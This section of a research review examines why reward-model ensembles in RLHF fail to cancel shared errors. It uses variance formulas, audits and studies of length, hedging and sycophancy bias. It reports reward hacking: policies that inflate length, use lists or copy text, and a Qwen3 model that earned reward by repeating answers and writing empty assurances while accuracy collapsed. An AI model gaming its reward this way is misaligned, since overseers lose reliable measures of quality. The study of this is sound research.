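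Yang and Park (2026) did include a new task in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, and finetuned each to compute angles between pairs of cities. Accuracy on combinations of cities absent from the finetuning data ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Changing the finetuning seed usually had a much smaller effect. This supports the Google team's view that the important differences arise in pretraining, but it also shows a limit of using pretraining seeds for diversity. By the paper's threshold, 216 of the 278 models failed to generalize, so an ensemble drawn at random would consist mostly of models that fail.

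Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between pretrain and finetune ensembles with reward models built on current language models. Pretraining five large models would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option is to build the ensemble members on different public models, such as Llama and Gemma, whose reward models keep different leanings even after identical preference training. Christian and colleagues found that the underlying gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widens in larger versions of the two families, so this diversity may not fade with size. But different leanings do not necessarily produce different errors, and Afrin and Shihab's tests of panels do not show whether mixing families works better than using one.

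## Errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

To look for errors that ensemble members share, Eisenstein et al. examined policies after RLHF and identified by hand five ways in which the outputs had moved far from both the starting policy and the training comparisons. They tracked all five while training policies with pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models, whose rewards they averaged, and while training policies with each member alone.

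| Task | What changed | After RLHF with the ensemble | In the training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | Answers written as lists | About 50% of answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| | Text copied from the post | Doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| Factual news summaries | Length | Fell rapidly | No comparisons used |
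| | Numbers in the summary | Fell rapidly | No comparisons used |

The preference for lists was less widely shared than the other errors. Policies trained on only three of the five members wrote lists about half the time, but the ensemble's policy did so too. A majority is enough to raise the mean. If three members add a point for a list and two add nothing, the mean rises by 0.6. The team plotted these statistics only for the mean, so the plots don't show whether a more cautious way of combining the scores would have done better.

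The team called these changes hacks because they took the outputs so far from anything the reward models had trained on. Without human ratings, the statistics don't show that readers would like the new outputs less, and a somewhat longer summary can be better. T5-XXL, the main automatic evaluator, is little help here because the run that doubled the length of the Reddit summaries (λ = 0.01) also had the highest T5-XXL score of any 770-million-parameter run on that task. Either T5-XXL also overrates length, or the summaries improved in other ways that outweighed the added length.

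### Why the members might be wrong together

Eisenstein et al. measured this pattern, but their explanation for it is a conjecture. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes (here, good and bad responses) but are overconfident about inputs far from the training data. RLHF may push a policy to produce responses far from that data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein et al. expect the same problem in other methods of estimating uncertainty that ignore distance from the training data, and they recommend methods that measure this distance explicitly.

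The paper also finds that reward models agree less and less about how to rank summaries as RLHF proceeds. This is compatible with a shared bias toward length because the rankings compare five summaries from the same policy. Once that policy writes only long summaries, the shared bias hardly affects which of the five comes first, and the order depends on the members' individual quirks.

The five hacks probably have more than one cause. For length and copying, the human comparisons contain a slight bias that RLHF later exaggerates, and every member can learn that bias from the same data. The comparisons show no such bias toward lists, which suggests that the reward models' preference for them comes from something correlated with lists, or from pretraining. For the news summaries, even a perfect model of whether a summary follows from the article would reward leaving out the numbers, so no amount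 of variety among the members could fix this.

### How much error averaging leaves in place

Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for the error that remains after averaging. Write each member's score as the response's true quality plus an error. Suppose that each of *J* members has an error variance of σ², and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors then contains *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by *J*² gives the variance of the mean error:

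Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, while the second approaches ρσ². Equivalently, the effective number of independent members is *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

| Error correlation ρ | Remaining variance, 5 members | Remaining variance, unlimited members | Effective members out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
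| 0 | 0.20 σ² | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 σ² | 0.50 σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 σ² | 0.80 σ² | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members remove 40% of the error variance, and any number of further members can remove only another 10%.

Choosing the highest-scoring response makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab show that if the mean error has variance *v* and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the best of *n* responses overstates its quality by at most √(2*v* log *n*) on average, apart from any constant that applies to all responses to the prompt. With ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of five has the same bound at *n* = 1,024 as a single member at *n* = 64. Sampling sixteen times as many responses can therefore cancel the ensemble's improvement in the bound, although the actual overstatement may be well below it. The result does not extend to full RLHF, where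 the policy changes in response to the reward models' errors.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of quality

The formula requires the error correlation, which cannot be calculated from the members' scores alone. In the Google study, scores from 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining had a correlation of roughly 0.76 on Reddit summaries. If the errors are unrelated to quality, that figure is consistent with an error correlation of zero, with all the agreement due to real differences in quality, but also with one of 0.76, with none of it due to quality.

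Afrin and Shihab prove the general point by splitting each member's error into a part *c* that all members share and a part *u* that is its own. If these parts are independent, and the members' own parts have equal variance,

Var(mean error) = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*,

average disagreement = Var(*u*) · (*J* − 1)/*J*,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared part does not appear in the second line. If five members all give a long summary a score of 3, it may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 and all five may overrate it by two points. The scores are the same in both cases. Subtracting the standard deviation, as one of the Google team's combining rules does, takes nothing off the score in either case.

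Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or checkable answers, or further assumptions about how the errors arise. But the outside measure has errors too. When an analyst subtracts one noisy quality rating from every member's score, the noise enters all the estimated errors at once and looks like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because only the real error would be common to both sets of estimates. However, two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as outside measures had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so outside measures are least reliable on prompts that have no answer to check.

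In an audit with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.55. The panel combined two DeBERTa models with one model built on Gemma and one built on Mistral. It chose among 32 responses from each of two small language models. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the panel reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's score by 33% and 46% for the two language models, but reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available response by only 10% and 16%.

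The audit is small, with 200 test prompts and only one panel of four, and it cannot show whether mixing model families helped. It also measured errors against a single Llama-based reward model, whose own noise would make the panel's members look less independent than they are.

### A theorem that averaging works

A proof published in May 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) considers a policy that maximizes the RLHF objective exactly, using the mean of *n* reward models. As *n* grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on a perfect reward model. The bound on the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves it.

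The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, that the reward models are independent draws from the same distribution, such as separate training runs, and that the average over this distribution equals the true reward. Once the data and training method are fixed, runs with different random seeds are independent draws. However, the assumption about the average fails. If every run learns to overrate long summaries, the average over all possible runs overrates them too, and adding members brings the ensemble closer to that biased average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work. Their theorem therefore covers the errors that vary from run to run, and it is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's limit.

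### Whether more varied members solve the problem

If training runs that differ only in the seed share too many errors, an obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on school mathematics. They asked ordinary language models, rather than trained reward models, whether an answer was correct, and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judging its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

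Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the combined reward rose. Because the combined reward is an average of logarithms, one low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had assigned it 31%. A trick therefore has to work on nearly all the evaluators to earn a high reward, which makes the collapse stronger evidence of shared error than it may appear.

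A little outside information helped more than adding the three extra model families. When Qwen3 judged its own answers with the correct answer included in 10% of the judging prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This fits the argument that an ensemble needs an outside measure of quality, though such a measure is easy to get in mathematics. The panel of four evaluators was also not completely fixed, because one of them was the model being trained.

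Data from many more models suggest that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

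Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, which would then be agreeing on right answers that the key marks wrong. Still, the result gives little reason to expect errors to become more independent as models improve. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a panel of nine advanced language models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula that Afrin and Shihab use. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

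### How the shared biases have changed

The specific biases found in 2023 poorly predict those of current reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones built on Llama or Qwen. For school mathematics problems, they used a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a version of the correct solution that a language model had padded to almost three times the length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after a correction for length.

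| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the well-known bias toward longer answers. All four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one, probably because their developers curated the training data to remove the bias toward length. The reversal depends on the task. Among 64 answers to the same everyday instruction, three of the four newer models still scored longer answers slightly higher.

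Averaging can at least partly cancel opposite biases, but not a bias that all the models share. Fein and colleagues found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in all five models. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" for wrong values of X, where the hedged version should score higher. Across the five reward models and four sets of questions, the confident version won most of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was the Allen AI model on one set of factual questions, where the hedged version won 62.6% of the time. Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often it beat a confident wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

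The correction works inside the reward model. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over long correct solutions, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for length. They then replaced *h* with

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

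which removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*, and computed the score from what remained. For the Allen AI model, the gap between short and long solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6. For Skywork Llama 8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its bias and was left guessing, since it could not tell right from wrong on these problems in the first place. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

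The same method greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but it also weakened the preference for direct answers that were correct. On the mathematics questions that Skywork Qwen 8B judged correctly, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer every time before the correction and 73.6% of the time afterwards.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favor responses that agree with the user. Even on questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also removed agreement with right suggestions. On one set of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with right ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, the Allen AI model agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the correction.

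Fein and colleagues also doubt that removing one direction could fix the models' sensitivity to writing style. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text that was more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, if that model's typical text is better.

A developer who builds a correction like this must already know about the bias and have examples of it, and that information again comes from outside the ensemble. Removing a known bias can also expose another. In an experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026), a length penalty during RLHF shortened a policy's responses as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.
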